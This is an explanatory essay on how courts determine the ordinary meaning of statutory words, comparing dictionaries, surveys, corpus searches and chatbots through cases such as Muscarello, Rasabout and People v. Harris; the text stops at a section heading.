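# Corpus Linguistics and Language Models as Tools for Finding Ordinary Meaning

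## Ordinary meaning and the tools for finding it

In law, the ordinary meaning of a word or phrase is what it would convey in context to ordinary speakers of the language. Courts look for it when a dispute over a statute, a contract or an insurance policy depends on a word that the text does not define. In the United States, where most of this debate has taken place, the phrase "ordinary meaning" is common in case law. The lawyer Stephen Mouritsen reports in *Ordinary meaning in common law legal interpretation* that a Google Scholar search in May 2021 found it in some 223,000 cases. Judges have mostly relied on their own sense of English or a dictionary to decide what a word ordinarily means. In the past fifteen years or so, some have searched large collections of real usage instead, and since 2024 a few have asked a chatbot.

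These methods measure different things, and it is hard to say which measures the right thing because courts have never agreed on what "ordinary" means.

### Why courts appeal to ordinary meaning

One reason to follow ordinary meaning is fair notice. People have to be able to read the law that binds them, and most will read it the way they read anything else. In *Feliciano v. Department of Transportation* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held that people may rely on the ordinary meaning of the law that governs them, absent evidence that Congress intended a specialised sense. A federal employee who had gone on active military duty "during a national emergency" claimed extra pay, and the question was whether his service also had to be connected to the emergency. The majority held that "during" normally means only that two things overlap in time. The justices split 5–4, and SCOTUSblog's case page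 lists Thomas, Alito, Kagan and Jackson in dissent. The split did not follow familiar political lines, and competent speakers can disagree about even a very common word.

The other main reason for relying on ordinary meaning is to limit judges' discretion. The U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) reasoned that if judges could remodel or update old statutes, they would be changing words that only Congress and the President had the authority to adopt. An external standard is supposed to prevent this. *Judging Corpus Linguistics* (Slocum and Gries 2020) describes dictionaries, and more recently databases of usage, as ways to distance an interpretation from the judge's preferences. Another argument is democratic accountability, since voters know to blame the legislature if a faithful reading of a statute produces an unpopular result.

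These reasons underlie textualism, the view that judges should apply what a text's words conveyed to reasonable readers when it was written. Its traditional rival, purposivism, gives priority to the aim behind the law. Brannon (2023), in *Statutory Interpretation*, a guide for members of Congress, illustrates the difference with a 2006 case about a statute that let parents who won a lawsuit against a school district recover "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs". The parents had also paid an expert, and the majority held that "attorneys' fees" did not cover that expense. Justice Breyer, in dissent, would have included it. He admitted that his reading was "linguistically the less natural" but thought it closer to what Congress was trying to do.

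The two camps overlap. Purposivists also start with the text, and textualists read words in context, so neither camp is committed to reading words literally. In *Bostock*, however, Justice Kavanaugh accused the textualist majority of applying the statute's literal meaning instead of its ordinary meaning.

The plain meaning rule is a separate doctrine, under which a court does not look to outside evidence of meaning when the text is clear. English judges stated a version of it in 1844, and American courts inherited it. A judge who finds the text clear can refuse to consider, for example, the committee reports that explain why Congress passed the law. If a judge finds a criminal law genuinely ambiguous, the "rule of lenity" resolves the ambiguity in the defendant's favour. A good deal can therefore depend on whether a judge thinks a word is clear, apart from what the judge thinks it means.

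Ordinary meaning is also only a presumption. It does not apply when a statute defines the word, or when the word is a term of art, as the Supreme Court found "access" to be in a computing statute.

### What "ordinary" might mean

The most influential attempt to sort out the confusion is *Judging Ordinary Meaning* (2018), by Thomas Lee, then a justice of the Utah Supreme Court, and Mouritsen. They found that judges used "ordinary" for several points on a scale of frequency. The lowest point is a possible meaning, one that somebody has been known to use. A common meaning is next, followed by the most frequent one. The highest point is a meaning so dominant that it is nearly the only one, which is roughly what courts mean by "plain" meaning. The prototype, which is separate from this scale, is the example that people associate most strongly with the word. A robin, for instance, is a better example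 of a bird than an ostrich is.

An invented dispute shows how much the choice can affect the result. A village hall's hire agreement charges £5 "for each drink served after ten o'clock". After ten one evening, the hirer serves 40 mugs of broth, 30 coffees, 20 thimble-sized tasting measures of whisky and 10 glasses of wine. Suppose that both sides accept the following facts about English. People occasionally call broth a drink. They commonly call any beverage a drink, but they don't usually count broth as a beverage. In writing about evening parties, the word "drink" most often means an alcoholic drink. The word makes most people think of a full glass of something like beer or wine.

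If any possible meaning counts, the hirer owes £500 for all 100 servings. The common meaning excludes the broth, which reduces the bill to £300. The most frequent meaning also excludes the coffee, leaving £150. If only things close to the prototype count, the hirer owes £50 for the wine. The parties agree on every fact about usage but are still £450 apart. More evidence about how people talk would not settle the case, because someone has to decide which kind of fact matters.

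Some cases have depended on whether a word's ordinary meaning is its most common sense or any acceptable one. In *Taniguchi v. Kan Pacific Saipan* (2012), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a person who translates documents is an "interpreter", whose fees the losing side in a lawsuit must pay. The six justices in the majority held that an interpreter is normally someone who translates speech. The three dissenters did not seriously dispute that this was the more common sense, but they thought it was enough that the written sense was acceptable usage. Lee and Mouritsen also find judges switching from one definition of ordinary meaning to another within a single opinion, usually without acknowledging it.

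Prototypes are harder to pin down than frequencies, but they are not mere impressions. The linguist Stefan Gries (2026), in *Ordinary Meaning in Legal Interpretation*, treats a prototype as a bundle of features with high "cue validity". In its simplest version, the cue validity of a feature is the probability that a thing belongs to the category, given that it has the feature. In his toy example, 102 things have beaks and 100 of them are birds, so

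P(bird | beak) = 100/102 ≈ 0.98.

A beak is therefore a very good cue. The calculation doesn't depend on how often people write about beaks, so a prototype can differ from the most frequent use of a word.

Interpreters usually don't ask to whom a meaning is ordinary, or at what time. A contract between two shipping firms and an insurance policy sold to the public have different readers. Usage also changes over time. The earliest sense of "car" in the *Oxford English Dictionary* is a wheeled, usually horse-drawn conveyance, so a law about importing cars would mean something different depending on the century it was written in.

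### Senses and their edges

The dispute over the village hall raises two questions. The first is about sense, or which of a word's meanings applies. Here, "drink" could mean any beverage or only an alcoholic one. The second is about extension, or everything the word applies to in a given sense. Even if both sides agree that "drink" means any beverage, they can still disagree about whether broth is one.

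A word is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings, and vague when it has one meaning with unclear boundaries. "Drink" is ambiguous because it can mean any beverage or only an alcoholic one. It is also vague, because broth can gradually thicken into a stew, with no exact point at which it stops being a drink. In *Corpus Linguistics in Legal Interpretation*, Mouritsen (2017) names both ambiguity and vagueness as sources of the uncertainty that judges have to resolve.

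Counting uses can help a judge choose between two senses of a word, since one may be far more common in the relevant setting. It helps much less in deciding where a category's boundary lies. A drink invented this morning counts as a drink although no text mentions it, and a rare drink may be missing from a very large collection of texts simply because few people write about it. Gries criticizes most legal work with usage data for treating a word's meaning as a list of the examples that turn up. He would rather start from the features that define the category and ask whether the new case has them.

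### Intuition, dictionaries, surveys and corpora

A judge's own intuition is the easiest tool to use, and it works for most words, but it tends to fail on the words that reach court. The most common words have the most senses, so people are more likely to disagree about "carry" or "use" than about a rare word. People also overestimate how many others share their reading, a tendency psychologists call false consensus bias. A judge can find a text perfectly clear and be unable to tell from reading it that most other readers understand it differently.

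The Supreme Court hardly used dictionaries before 1987, but by Gries's account up to a third of its statutory decisions now cite one. A dictionary records the senses in which people have used a word. It can show that a meaning is possible, which is useful when one side seems to have made its meaning up, but it does not rank the senses for a particular context. Judges have sometimes treated the first sense listed as the main one, but *Webster's Third* and the *Oxford English Dictionary*, both favourites of the courts, list senses from oldest to newest. Citing several dictionaries adds less than it seems to, because lexicographers have always borrowed from each other.

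*Smith v. United States* (1993) shows how a court relying on dictionaries can mistake a possible meaning for the ordinary one. Smith had offered to trade an automatic weapon for cocaine, and the law imposed a longer sentence on anyone who "uses" a firearm in a drug crime. The majority relied on dictionary definitions of "use" broad enough to include barter. Justice Scalia objected that a person who asks whether you use a cane wants to know whether you walk with one, not whether you display your grandfather's silver-handled stick in the hall. Slocum and Gries later examined 159 instances of "use" with a word for a weapon and found none that meant trading it.

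Researchers can use surveys to ask the public directly what words mean. Chief Justice Roberts once suggested from the bench that the most useful approach might be to poll a hundred ordinary speakers of English, and in a 2024 dissent Justice Gorsuch cited a survey about how people read the phrase "does not have A, B, and C". The great advantage of surveys is that researchers can describe the exact case in dispute and vary one detail at a time. But surveys are expensive, and they cannot be given to people who were reading in 1868. They also collect metalinguistic judgments, which are statements about what words mean, and people do not always use words the way they say they do.

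A corpus is a searchable collection of naturally occurring text or speech, built to represent a kind of language use. Its compilers decide whose language to represent, from what period and what kinds of writing, and sample accordingly, which distinguishes a corpus from a pile of documents or a Google search. The Corpus of Historical American English, for example, holds between 10 and 20 million words for each decade back to 1810. A search returns concordance lines, which show each occurrence of a word in context, and can also list collocates, the words that appear nearby more often than chance would predict. Anyone can repeat the search and check the lines, which is the method's best feature. Its main weakness is that a corpus contains only what people happened to write about. Surveys and corpora can also give conflicting answers, as they have for "vehicle".

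### How a chatbot produces an answer

The newest proposed tool is the language model behind chatbots, a neural network trained to predict text. In 2024, Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta proposed consulting chatbots about ordinary meaning. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gives lawyers the clearest account of how these models work. The team, which comes from linguistics, computer science and law, is sceptical of Newsom's proposal.

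A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "They went to the pub for a", the token "drink" should get a high probability and "tractor" one close to zero. Multiplying these token probabilities together gives the probability of a whole passage:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

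Here each w is a token, and the bar means "given the tokens before it".

A language model learns to assign useful probabilities through pretraining. The network begins with random internal numbers, called weights, so its predictions are useless at first. Developers run it on a large amount of text and adjust the weights slightly each time so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. A large model has billions of weights and trains on trillions of such examples. The resulting weights reflect patterns of usage, often very subtle ones, but nobody can inspect them to count how many times "drink" meant beer in the training text.

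A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Waldon and colleagues asked an older pretrained model to write a haiku about Georgetown's football team. It continued with a line about winning contributions earning a free pass to the next game, as if the request came from a competition notice. GPT-4o wrote a haiku when given the same words. Much of the difference comes from instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests paired with suitable responses. Developers then usually train the model on ratings of its answers. In one public dataset from Nvidia, annotators scored answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

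None of those scores measures how faithfully an answer reflects everyday usage. Waldon and colleagues argue that these later stages pull a chatbot away from ordinary language, because researchers write the examples specifically for tuning and sometimes generate them automatically. The worry is fair, but they do not show how far the tuning shifts a model's answers about any particular word. Outsiders cannot check this for most commercial chatbots because they cannot inspect the tuning data.

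The software combines a user's question with standing instructions that the user does not see, and sometimes with pages from a web search. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The software usually picks partly by chance. For example, the model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" a probability of 0.3 after "Is a mug of broth a drink?" If the software draws in proportion to those numbers, a judge who asks once has a 70% chance of seeing "Yes" and a 30% chance of seeing "No", probably with a fluent explanation either way. If the software always takes the most likely token, the judge will see "Yes" every time and won't see that "No" had a probability of 0.3.

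In both cases, the 0.7 is the probability that this model, after its tuning, assigns to the token "Yes" following that exact string of text, so rewording the question may change the number. It does not mean that 70 per cent of speakers would call broth a drink, or that 70 per cent of the texts in the training data do. A corpus search that finds 70 uses out of 100 produces a count, and the other side's lawyer can read the hundred lines. Asking a chatbot what a word covers, which Waldon and colleagues call a direct query, is closer in form to a survey question, since both ask for a statement about language. But survey answers come from a known group of people, and a chatbot's answer does not.

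## What "carries a firearm" means in a corpus

A standard test case for corpus evidence involves the same firearms law as *Smith v. United States*. That law sets a five-year mandatory prison term for anyone who "uses or carries a firearm" during and in relation to a drug trafficking crime. *Smith* was about "uses". Five years later the Supreme Court had to decide what "carries" means, and the justices again disagreed about the meaning of a common word.

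### The locked glove compartment

Police found a handgun locked in the glove compartment of the truck Frank Muscarello was using to transport marijuana for sale. The U.S. Supreme Court heard his appeal together with that of two other defendants, whose guns federal agents had found in the trunk of a car. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), five justices held that people carry a firearm if they knowingly possess it and convey it in a vehicle they accompany, even in a locked compartment. The four dissenters would have required the gun to be on the person and ready for use. Justice Thomas joined the majority and Justice Scalia joined the dissent, although both were committed textualists.

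Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, started with dictionaries. The first definition of "carry" in the *Oxford English Dictionary* is conveying things by cart, ship or other vehicle, while carrying on the person comes twenty-sixth. He also traced the word to a Latin term for a cart. He then cited examples from literature. In the King James Bible, a king's servants carry him to Jerusalem in a chariot. Robinson Crusoe carries things away in his boat, and in *Moby-Dick* Queequeg borrows a wheelbarrow to carry his heavy chest.

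Breyer then took the less usual step of searching two newspaper databases for sentences that contained forms of "carry", "vehicle" and "weapon" together. He found thousands, and a random sample suggested that perhaps more than a third were about carrying guns in a car.

Justice Ginsburg's dissent used the same kinds of sources. It cited *Black's Law Dictionary*, which defined carrying arms as bearing them on the person. She pointed out that other translations of the same Bible verse have the servants "conveying" the king or "bringing" him. She also quoted Theodore Roosevelt's advice to speak softly and carry a big stick, and an episode of the television comedy MASH in which an army surgeon offers to carry books, a torch and a tune but refuses to carry a gun. She wondered what meaning had turned up in the other two-thirds of the newspaper sentences.

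None of this could settle the matter, because a quotation proves only that somebody once used the word in a certain way, and either side could have kept finding more. The arguments about the statute itself were also inconclusive. Breyer thought that a drug dealer with a gun in the car was no less dangerous than one with a gun in his pocket. Ginsburg thought Congress could sensibly have reserved the mandatory term for guns the defendant had at hand and left the rest to the more flexible sentencing guidelines. The defendants pointed out that other parts of the firearms law use the word "transport", and that the majority's reading would cover a bus passenger with a gun in checked luggage. They also invoked the rule of lenity. The majority found none of the defendants' arguments convincing.

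In *The Dictionary Is Not a Fortress* (2010), published while he was a law student, Mouritsen criticised the assumptions about dictionaries behind opinions like this one and proposed using a corpus instead. The *Oxford* lists senses in historical order, which is poor evidence of what people usually mean today, and a word's origin is no better. Lee and Mouritsen later pointed out that, going by origin, December would be the tenth month and an anthology would be a bunch of flowers. Breyer's citation of the *Random House Dictionary*, whose first definition also favoured him, holds up better than the others because that dictionary's general policy is to list the most frequent senses first. Frequency is at least the right kind of evidence, though Lee and Mouritsen doubt that the editors had a representative sample on which to base the ranking.

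### The search, step by step

In 2018, Lee and Mouritsen used two corpora to study the Muscarello question. Their procedure is simple enough for a lawyer to follow, but each step involves a choice that can affect the result.

They first chose whose usage to examine and from what period. They mainly used American sources in the News on the Web (NOW) Corpus, which then held 5.2 billion words from online newspapers and magazines published since 2010. They chose it for its size, because rare uses of a word are more likely to appear in a larger corpus. But Congress passed the original version of the firearms law in 1968, so they also searched the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA), which covers that period but contains far less text.

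Software had marked each word in both corpora with its part of speech, so one search for the verb "carry" also found "carries", "carried" and "carrying".

They then listed the verb's collocates. The corpus software can rank these by mutual information, a score that compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

MI = log₂(observed co-occurrences / expected co-occurrences).

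Suppose a corpus of a million words contains "carry" 1,000 times and "gun" 500 times, and the software checks the four words on either side of each "carry". That makes 8,000 positions. Since "gun" makes up one word in 2,000, it would appear in about four of those positions by chance. If it appears in 64, the score is log₂(64/4) = 4. Very common words like "the" usually score low, because they would often appear near "carry" by chance.

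The top fifty collocates of "carry" in the NOW Corpus included "concealed", "gun" and "permit", but also "yards", "touchdowns", "virus" and "mosquitoes". Football players carry the ball, mosquitoes carry disease and crimes carry penalties. The list helped identify what to exclude and supplied near-synonyms for "firearm", but it could not show where a gun is when someone is said to be carrying it.

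To study how "carry" is used with firearms, Lee and Mouritsen had to narrow the search to "carry" within a few words of "firearm". Most of the resulting lines were about the disputed statute or others like it, so using them to interpret the statute would have been circular. They therefore added lines with "gun", "pistol", "handgun" and "rifle", words that are less common in legislation.

The slow part is coding, which means reading each concordance line and assigning it to a sense. Language Log's *Corpora and the Second Amendment* describes this process for the phrase "bear arms". The researcher downloads the lines to a spreadsheet, adds a column for the code, and goes back to the corpus for more context when a line is too short to decide. In Lee and Mouritsen's data, a suspect in body armour who tries to flee through a back door "carrying two handguns" clearly has them on him, as do people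 with handguns in shoulder holsters. But many sentences mention someone carrying a gun without any detail about how.

The final step was to count.

| Corpus | Lines read | On the person | In a vehicle | Unclear or unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOW | 271 | 104 | 5 | 162 |
| COHA | 28 | 18 | 2 | 8 |

Among the NOW lines that they could assign to one of the two senses, 95 per cent were about carrying on the person. The figure drops to 38 per cent of all the lines they read, because that total includes the 162 lines in the last column. Restatements of the result tend to omit those lines. Lee and Mouritsen's *The Corpus and the Critics* (2021), for example, gives the result as 104 out of 109 "codable" lines.

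The missing lines probably would not change which sense is more common. It would take another 99 lines about guns in vehicles to equal the count for carrying on the person, and a writer who has a gun in a car in mind will often mention the car. But the 2018 count combines unclear lines with irrelevant ones, so a reader cannot tell how many sentences could fit either sense. Coders have to classify those sentences by intuition, which the corpus is supposed to check. The historical result is also uncertain because the sample is small. If the 20 classified COHA lines are treated as a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of uses that mean carrying on the person runs from about 68 to 99 per cent.

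Other words gave less clear results. For "harbor", as in harbouring an alien, Lee and Mouritsen read 140 lines and found 23 about concealment, 32 about shelter, and another 83 that they could not place in either group. They deserve credit for not choosing between the two senses, because a method that always produced an answer would be easier to abuse.

Repeating one of these searches returns different sentences, because the software draws a random sample of lines and the NOW Corpus was growing by five or six million words a day. Lee and Mouritsen recommend saving the lines in a spreadsheet, and in 2021 they proposed that a judge who uses a corpus should ideally publish the coded lines as well. A sceptic could then dispute the coding of any individual line, which isn't possible when a judge relies only on their own sense of English.

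### From "most frequent" to "ordinary"

Lee and Mouritsen concluded that the data tended to support Ginsburg. People who write about carrying a firearm almost always mean carrying it on the person, and Lee and Mouritsen took this as a prima facie reason to limit the statute to that sense.

They did not claim to have shown that the majority was wrong. The two uses of "carry" are closely related, and they conceded that speakers who think first of a gun on the person might agree, when pressed, that a gun in the car counts too. The counts also could not show what Congress intended. A reader may take "carrying a firearm" one way in a news story and another way in a warning about prison, and they doubted that a corpus alone could capture this difference. If the evidence of meaning ran out, they would have openly turned to the rule of lenity.

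The more basic difficulty is that a sense can be rare in a corpus because the thing it describes is rare or seldom written about, even if the expression is a natural way to describe it. The language-and-law scholars Lawrence Solan and Tammy Gales raised this objection. Other critics add that newsworthiness distorts the count, since newspapers are more likely to report on someone who pulls out a gun than on someone who keeps one locked in a glove compartment.

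An invented example shows how serious the problem is. Suppose newspapers mention guns on people's bodies 1,900 times and guns in cars 100 times, and writers use the verb "carry" half the time in both situations. A search for "carry" will find 950 guns on the person and 50 in cars, a 95 to 5 split. Now suppose newspapers mention each situation 1,000 times, but writers use "carry" for 95 per cent of the guns on the person and only 5 per cent of the guns in cars. The search will again find 950 and 50, even though "carry" suits both situations equally well in the first case and writers avoid it for guns in cars in the second. Lee and Mouritsen found about the same split.

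To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to start from the situation instead of the verb. They could collect passages about people driving with guns in their cars and count how often the writers use "carry" rather than "keep", "have" or "transport". Lee and Mouritsen are probably right that a well-designed search in a large enough corpus could deal with situations that rarely arise. But their own search started from "carry", so it could not show whether a use was rare because the word fit the situation poorly or because people seldom wrote about that situation.

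The same point explains why Breyer's newspaper search gave such a different number. He required every sentence to mention a vehicle, which raised the share of guns in cars from about one in twenty to perhaps one in three. His search was good evidence that people use "carry" for guns in cars, but poor evidence that this is the primary meaning. Lee and Mouritsen's search was good evidence of what people usually mean by the phrase. Both results can be true because a common meaning need not be the most frequent one. Neither Breyer nor Ginsburg kept to one of these standards. Breyer called carrying in a vehicle the "primary" sense but relied on data showing, at most, that it was common. Ginsburg at one point defended her reading as "hardly implausible", a much lower standard than being the most frequent.

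Shlomo Klapper, in *(Mis)Judging Ordinary Meaning* (2019), calls it a "frequency fallacy" to infer ordinary meaning from frequency. He separates a word's extension, the things it applies to, from its abstraction, the general idea it expresses. Concordance lines give examples from the extension in proportion to how often people write about them, so the most common examples need not show the limits of the idea. *Webster's Third* defines "carry" as to "move while supporting", whether in a vehicle or in one's arms. If that is the right abstraction, a pistol locked in the glove compartment is an unusual example of a carried gun, as an ostrich is an unusual example of a bird. If "carry a firearm" instead expresses the idea of going about armed, the locked-up pistol is a doubtful example at best.

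Much therefore depends on whether carrying on the person and carrying in a vehicle are two senses or two examples of one sense. Counting uses cannot settle this, but linguists have tests for it. One is to use the word once with both meanings. "She carried a suitcase and a tune" sounds like a joke, which suggests that the word has two senses there. "She carried one pistol on her hip and another in the glove compartment" sounds much less strange, which supports the majority's reading, though not decisively. Lee and Mouritsen note that tests for separating senses can contradict each other, and that linguists have no agreed formula for separating them.

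Their first answer to the frequency objection, in 2018, was about fair notice. If people nearly always use "carries a firearm" to mean carrying it on the person, a member of the public who reads the statute will probably think of that meaning. A court that extends the statute to cars may then punish someone who had no fair warning from the text, even if most people would accept the broader reading on reflection.

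The defendant's argument about notice is weaker than it looks. Someone about to drive to a drug deal with a gun locked in the glove compartment needs to know whether the law covers that gun in that place. The corpus count doesn't help answer that, though it does help show what people think of first when they hear "carry a gun." Notice would be a better argument for the defendant if careful readers who were told about the locked compartment still disagreed about whether "carry" applied.

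In *The Corpus and the Critics*, Lee and Mouritsen call the frequency fallacy a straw man, saying they never proposed giving every word its most frequent sense. Mouritsen had written in 2010 that it would be "arbitrary" to read the firearms law in the on-the-person sense just because that sense was far more common, since Congress sometimes uses the less common sense of a word. They add that judges brought frequency into the debate by calling one meaning common and another rare. Their search was limited to uses of "carry" in which a human being carries a weapon, in the written English of the relevant country and period.

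The denial is fair for Mouritsen's earlier article but less so for the one he and Lee published in 2018. They started from the premise that the ordinary sense of a term is the one "which occurs most frequently in a properly controlled linguistic context". They treated this as a presumption that other evidence could rebut, so they did not follow the count blindly. But a judge who adopts the presumption and has no other evidence will end up with the most frequent sense. Narrowing the context doesn't solve the problem either, because even in sentences about people carrying weapons, the count still depends on where people usually have their guns and which of those cases get written about.

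In the more useful part of their reply, Lee and Mouritsen borrow the constitutional scholar Lawrence Solum's distinction between the meaning of a text and the applications people expected it to have. The framers may have been thinking of muskets when they wrote "arms" in the Second Amendment, but the word is more general than that. Lee and Mouritsen now say that the examples in a corpus are evidence of expected applications, which can help identify the conditions for belonging to a category but do not define its limits. They make the point about "vehicle", and it seems to apply to "carry" too. On this view, the count of 104 to 5 shows what most people, perhaps including members of Congress, would have pictured. It does not settle whether the word also covers something they did not picture.

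The corpus evidence is strong against Breyer's claim that carrying in a vehicle is the primary sense of "carry" today, but it does little to refute his more modest claim that the word includes carrying in a vehicle. Because the modest claim was enough to uphold Muscarello's sentence, the evidence does not support a ruling in his favor.

### Whose language a corpus should represent

Nearly all of this evidence came from journalists and other professional writers. Lee and Mouritsen defend that choice for a federal statute, arguing that such a statute applies to the whole country and that written American English varies less than speech. But the law professor Evan Zoldan argues that statutes have different purposes and audiences from the texts in a general corpus, so it is never appropriate to look for statutory meaning there. Anya Bernstein, another law professor, suggests looking at the people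 a statute affects. For drug sentencing laws, she writes, the relevant community might be African Americans, whom the police arrest and the courts convict in disproportionate numbers.

Lee and Mouritsen reply that legal theory should determine whose language the corpus represents. If the purpose of following ordinary meaning is fair warning, as Justice Holmes held in a case about a stolen aeroplane, the corpus should represent the public. If a court's job is to carry out Congress's intent, the corpus should represent legislators. They add that this is a reason to use a corpus, because a judge who builds or selects one has to say whose language it contains. Someone who relies on intuition makes the same choice without saying so, and usually chooses the language of well-educated lawyers.

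Their own example from another case shows that the choice can reverse the result. In *Mont v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court held by 5 to 4 that a person held in jail before trial was "imprisoned in connection with a conviction" if the time later counted towards a sentence. The majority relied on both general and legal dictionaries, while the dissent looked at how federal statutes use "imprisoned".

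Lee and Mouritsen searched for the verb "imprison" in a general corpus of contemporary American English and in a corpus of federal statutes, the U.S. Code. They report 200 usable lines from each. In the general corpus, 55 lines were about people held without a conviction, 30 were about people held after one, and 33 could have been either. Another 25 were unclear or had some other meaning, so these counts cover only 143 of the 200 lines. In the Code, 195 lines were about people held after a conviction, and none were clearly about anyone held before one. A judge would therefore find the majority's reading of "imprison" quite normal in everyday English but almost unheard of in the language of Congress.

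Even the lopsided result from the Code is open to the frequency objection. Federal statutes contain many penalty clauses under which an offender shall be "fined" or "imprisoned", so "imprison" there usually refers to punishment after a conviction. That does not show that legislators would refuse to use the word for someone in jail awaiting trial. A specialised corpus drawn from the right speakers can still over-represent the topics they most often have to write about.

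Using legal language to study "carries a firearm" would bring back the circularity that Lee and Mouritsen tried to avoid by adding "gun" and "pistol" to their search. By 1998 the federal appeals courts had unanimously agreed that the phrase could cover a gun in a car. Their opinions would supply plenty of examples of lawyers using "carry" that way, but many of those lawyers would have been following precedent, which since 1998 has meant *Muscarello*.

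## What happened when judges searched corpora

Lee and Mouritsen published their count of "carry" twenty years after *Muscarello* was decided. By then a few American judges, including Lee, had searched corpora for cases they were deciding. In each case below, the judges who relied on a search found that it supported a reading they also defended on other grounds.

### Twelve shots in Utah

In 2007 Andy Rasabout fired twelve shots from a car at a house with a rival gang member inside. A jury convicted him of twelve counts of unlawfully discharging a firearm. The trial judge merged them into one, and an appeals court restored all twelve. In *State of Utah v. Andy Rasabout* (2015), the Utah Supreme Court had to decide whether each shot was a separate "discharge".

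The justices agreed that it was. The majority relied on a dictionary that gave "to shoot" as one meaning of "discharge", and on the statute's definition of a firearm as a device that expels "a projectile". Lee reached the same result but objected that "discharge" can also mean to unload or empty. That meaning favored Rasabout, who had arguably emptied his gun only once. Lee thought his colleagues had chosen between the two meanings by intuition without admitting it.

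He began with Google News, where he found 43 recent articles containing "discharge a firearm". He set 15 aside as unclear, and in 27 of the other 28 the phrase clearly meant a single shot. But Google keeps its ranking method secret, and the same search may give different results on another computer. He therefore turned to the Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA), which then held about 410 million words, and looked for "discharge" within five words of "firearm", "gun" or "weapon". The search returned 86 lines, and his opinion accounts for 81 of them.

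| What the line described | Lines |
|---|---|
| Clearly a single bullet | 12 |
| An accidental discharge | 16 |
| Probably a single shot, given the circumstances | 15 |
| A burst of bullets | 1 |
| Too little detail to tell | 36 |
| Something else (a patient leaving hospital) | 1 |

Lee concluded that people overwhelmingly use the word for a single shot, which was true of 43 of the 44 lines he could classify. The majority complained that he had discarded 36 lines and that another 31 depended on an assumption. Lee answered that he had saved the search online, so his colleagues could check whether any of those lines weakened his case. Chief Justice Durrant checked and found no flaws, but still declined to rely on the search.

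The opinions don't discuss a more serious problem, which is that Lee had very few sentences about people who fired repeatedly. A single accidental shot is a discharge whether the word means one bullet or one bout of firing. Sentences about single shots therefore rule out the idea that only emptying the magazine counts, but they don't show how many discharges there are when someone pulls the trigger twelve times in a row. Two of the news articles described each discharge as a separate event, which supports his reading. The COCA line about a burst tends to support the other reading, so the evidence for "overwhelmingly" is weak.

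### Whether a judge should be doing this

The majority's main objection was that Lee had done the research without being asked, and Rasabout's lawyers had never had a chance to answer it. The majority also said that linguistics is a science, and that courts normally learn about scientific matters from experts. If every dispute over a word required opposing linguists, they argued, only wealthy litigants could afford to go to court. They also noted that COCA contained no statutes, so it left out the Utah legislature, "the only speaker that matters".

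Lee replied that Utah's judicial ethics code stops judges from investigating the facts of a case, but that the meaning of a statute is a question of law. He argued that judges routinely research the law themselves and read history without training in it. The parties had not had a chance to answer the majority's intuition either, which he compared to a sample of one. He would use a corpus only as a tie-breaker, when context had not ruled out either meaning. He could also cite the court's unanimous decision two years earlier, which relied on a Google News search that found 27 relevant examples to decide what "out of the state" meant.

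Lee has the better argument about propriety. It would be strange to let a judge look a word up but not look at how people use it. The majority's point about reliability is harder to answer. The majority said it would accept a published study or an expert's report, because other people would have had a chance to find the mistakes. Editors check a dictionary entry before any judge reads it. A judge who sorts 81 lines alone is producing new evidence, which outsiders first see in an opinion that already binds the parties.

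Durrant took a middle position. He thought corpora might prove useful but wanted the parties to raise the evidence and argue about it first. As a warning, he cited the federal judge Richard Posner, who in 2012 had used Google to find out what "harboring" an alien means. Posner got 50,800 hits for "harboring fugitives" and 184 for "harboring guests", and concluded that the word implies shielding people from the authorities. He had chosen the phrases himself, and his list did not include "aliens", the word in the statute. In *Craig v. Provo City* (2016), the Utah court encouraged lawyers to do corpus analysis by commending the city for its briefing on corpus linguistics.

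### Whether lies are "information"

The Michigan Supreme Court was more willing to use a corpus than Lee's colleagues had been. A post quoted in Language Log's *Corpus-based judicial opinions* calls it the first state supreme court to embrace the method. It used one in *People v. Harris* (2016), a case that began when a police officer beat a motorist during a stop. Prosecutors charged him and two other officers with obstruction of justice for lying about the beating to their employer's investigators. Michigan law bars prosecutors from using an officer's "involuntary statement", which it defines as "information" provided under threat of losing the job. The question, as Kibbee put it in *Lawyers, Linguists and Truthiness* (2018), was whether lies are information.

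The majority found the dictionaries inconclusive because they define "information" with words like "knowledge", "intelligence" and "news". It then searched COCA for adjectives that appear near the word. Of the adjectives about truth, "accurate" was the most common, and "false" and "inaccurate" were also common. The majority inferred that "information" on its own can be true or false, presumably because "accurate information" would be redundant and "false information" contradictory if the word already implied truth.

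Justice Markman dissented on this point in *People of Michigan v. William Little*, one of the appeals the court decided together. He argued that people often use "information" without any adjective about its truth, and that the word then implies something true, so somebody who tells you a falsehood has not given you information. On this view, writers add "false" because readers would otherwise assume the information was true.

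The two sides disagreed about what an adjective does to a noun, not about what was in the corpus. A false statement is still a statement, but false teeth are not teeth, and a decoy duck is not a duck no matter how often "decoy" appears next to "duck". A list of collocates cannot show which pattern "false information" follows. More useful evidence would be sentences that use "information" without an adjective for something untrue, such as "police acted on information from a caller who had made the whole thing up".

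The majority said that it had read the lines in context and that writers often use "information" for false statements. But it quoted two news stories from 2006, the year the statute was passed, and both writers had put "false" in front of the word, so those examples don't answer Markman.

The majority's evidence from other statutes was stronger. Michigan legislators had written "truthful information" into several laws that protect witnesses from the use of their own testimony. One of those laws had included the word "truthful" since 1999, seven years before the legislature passed the police statute without it. Markman did not think such wording decisive, and the majority agreed that it was not enough on its own. Still, it came from the legislature whose statute the court was interpreting, and it concerned the same kind of problem. The court held that the statute covered the officers' lies,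 so prosecutors could not use them.

### Thapar and Stranch

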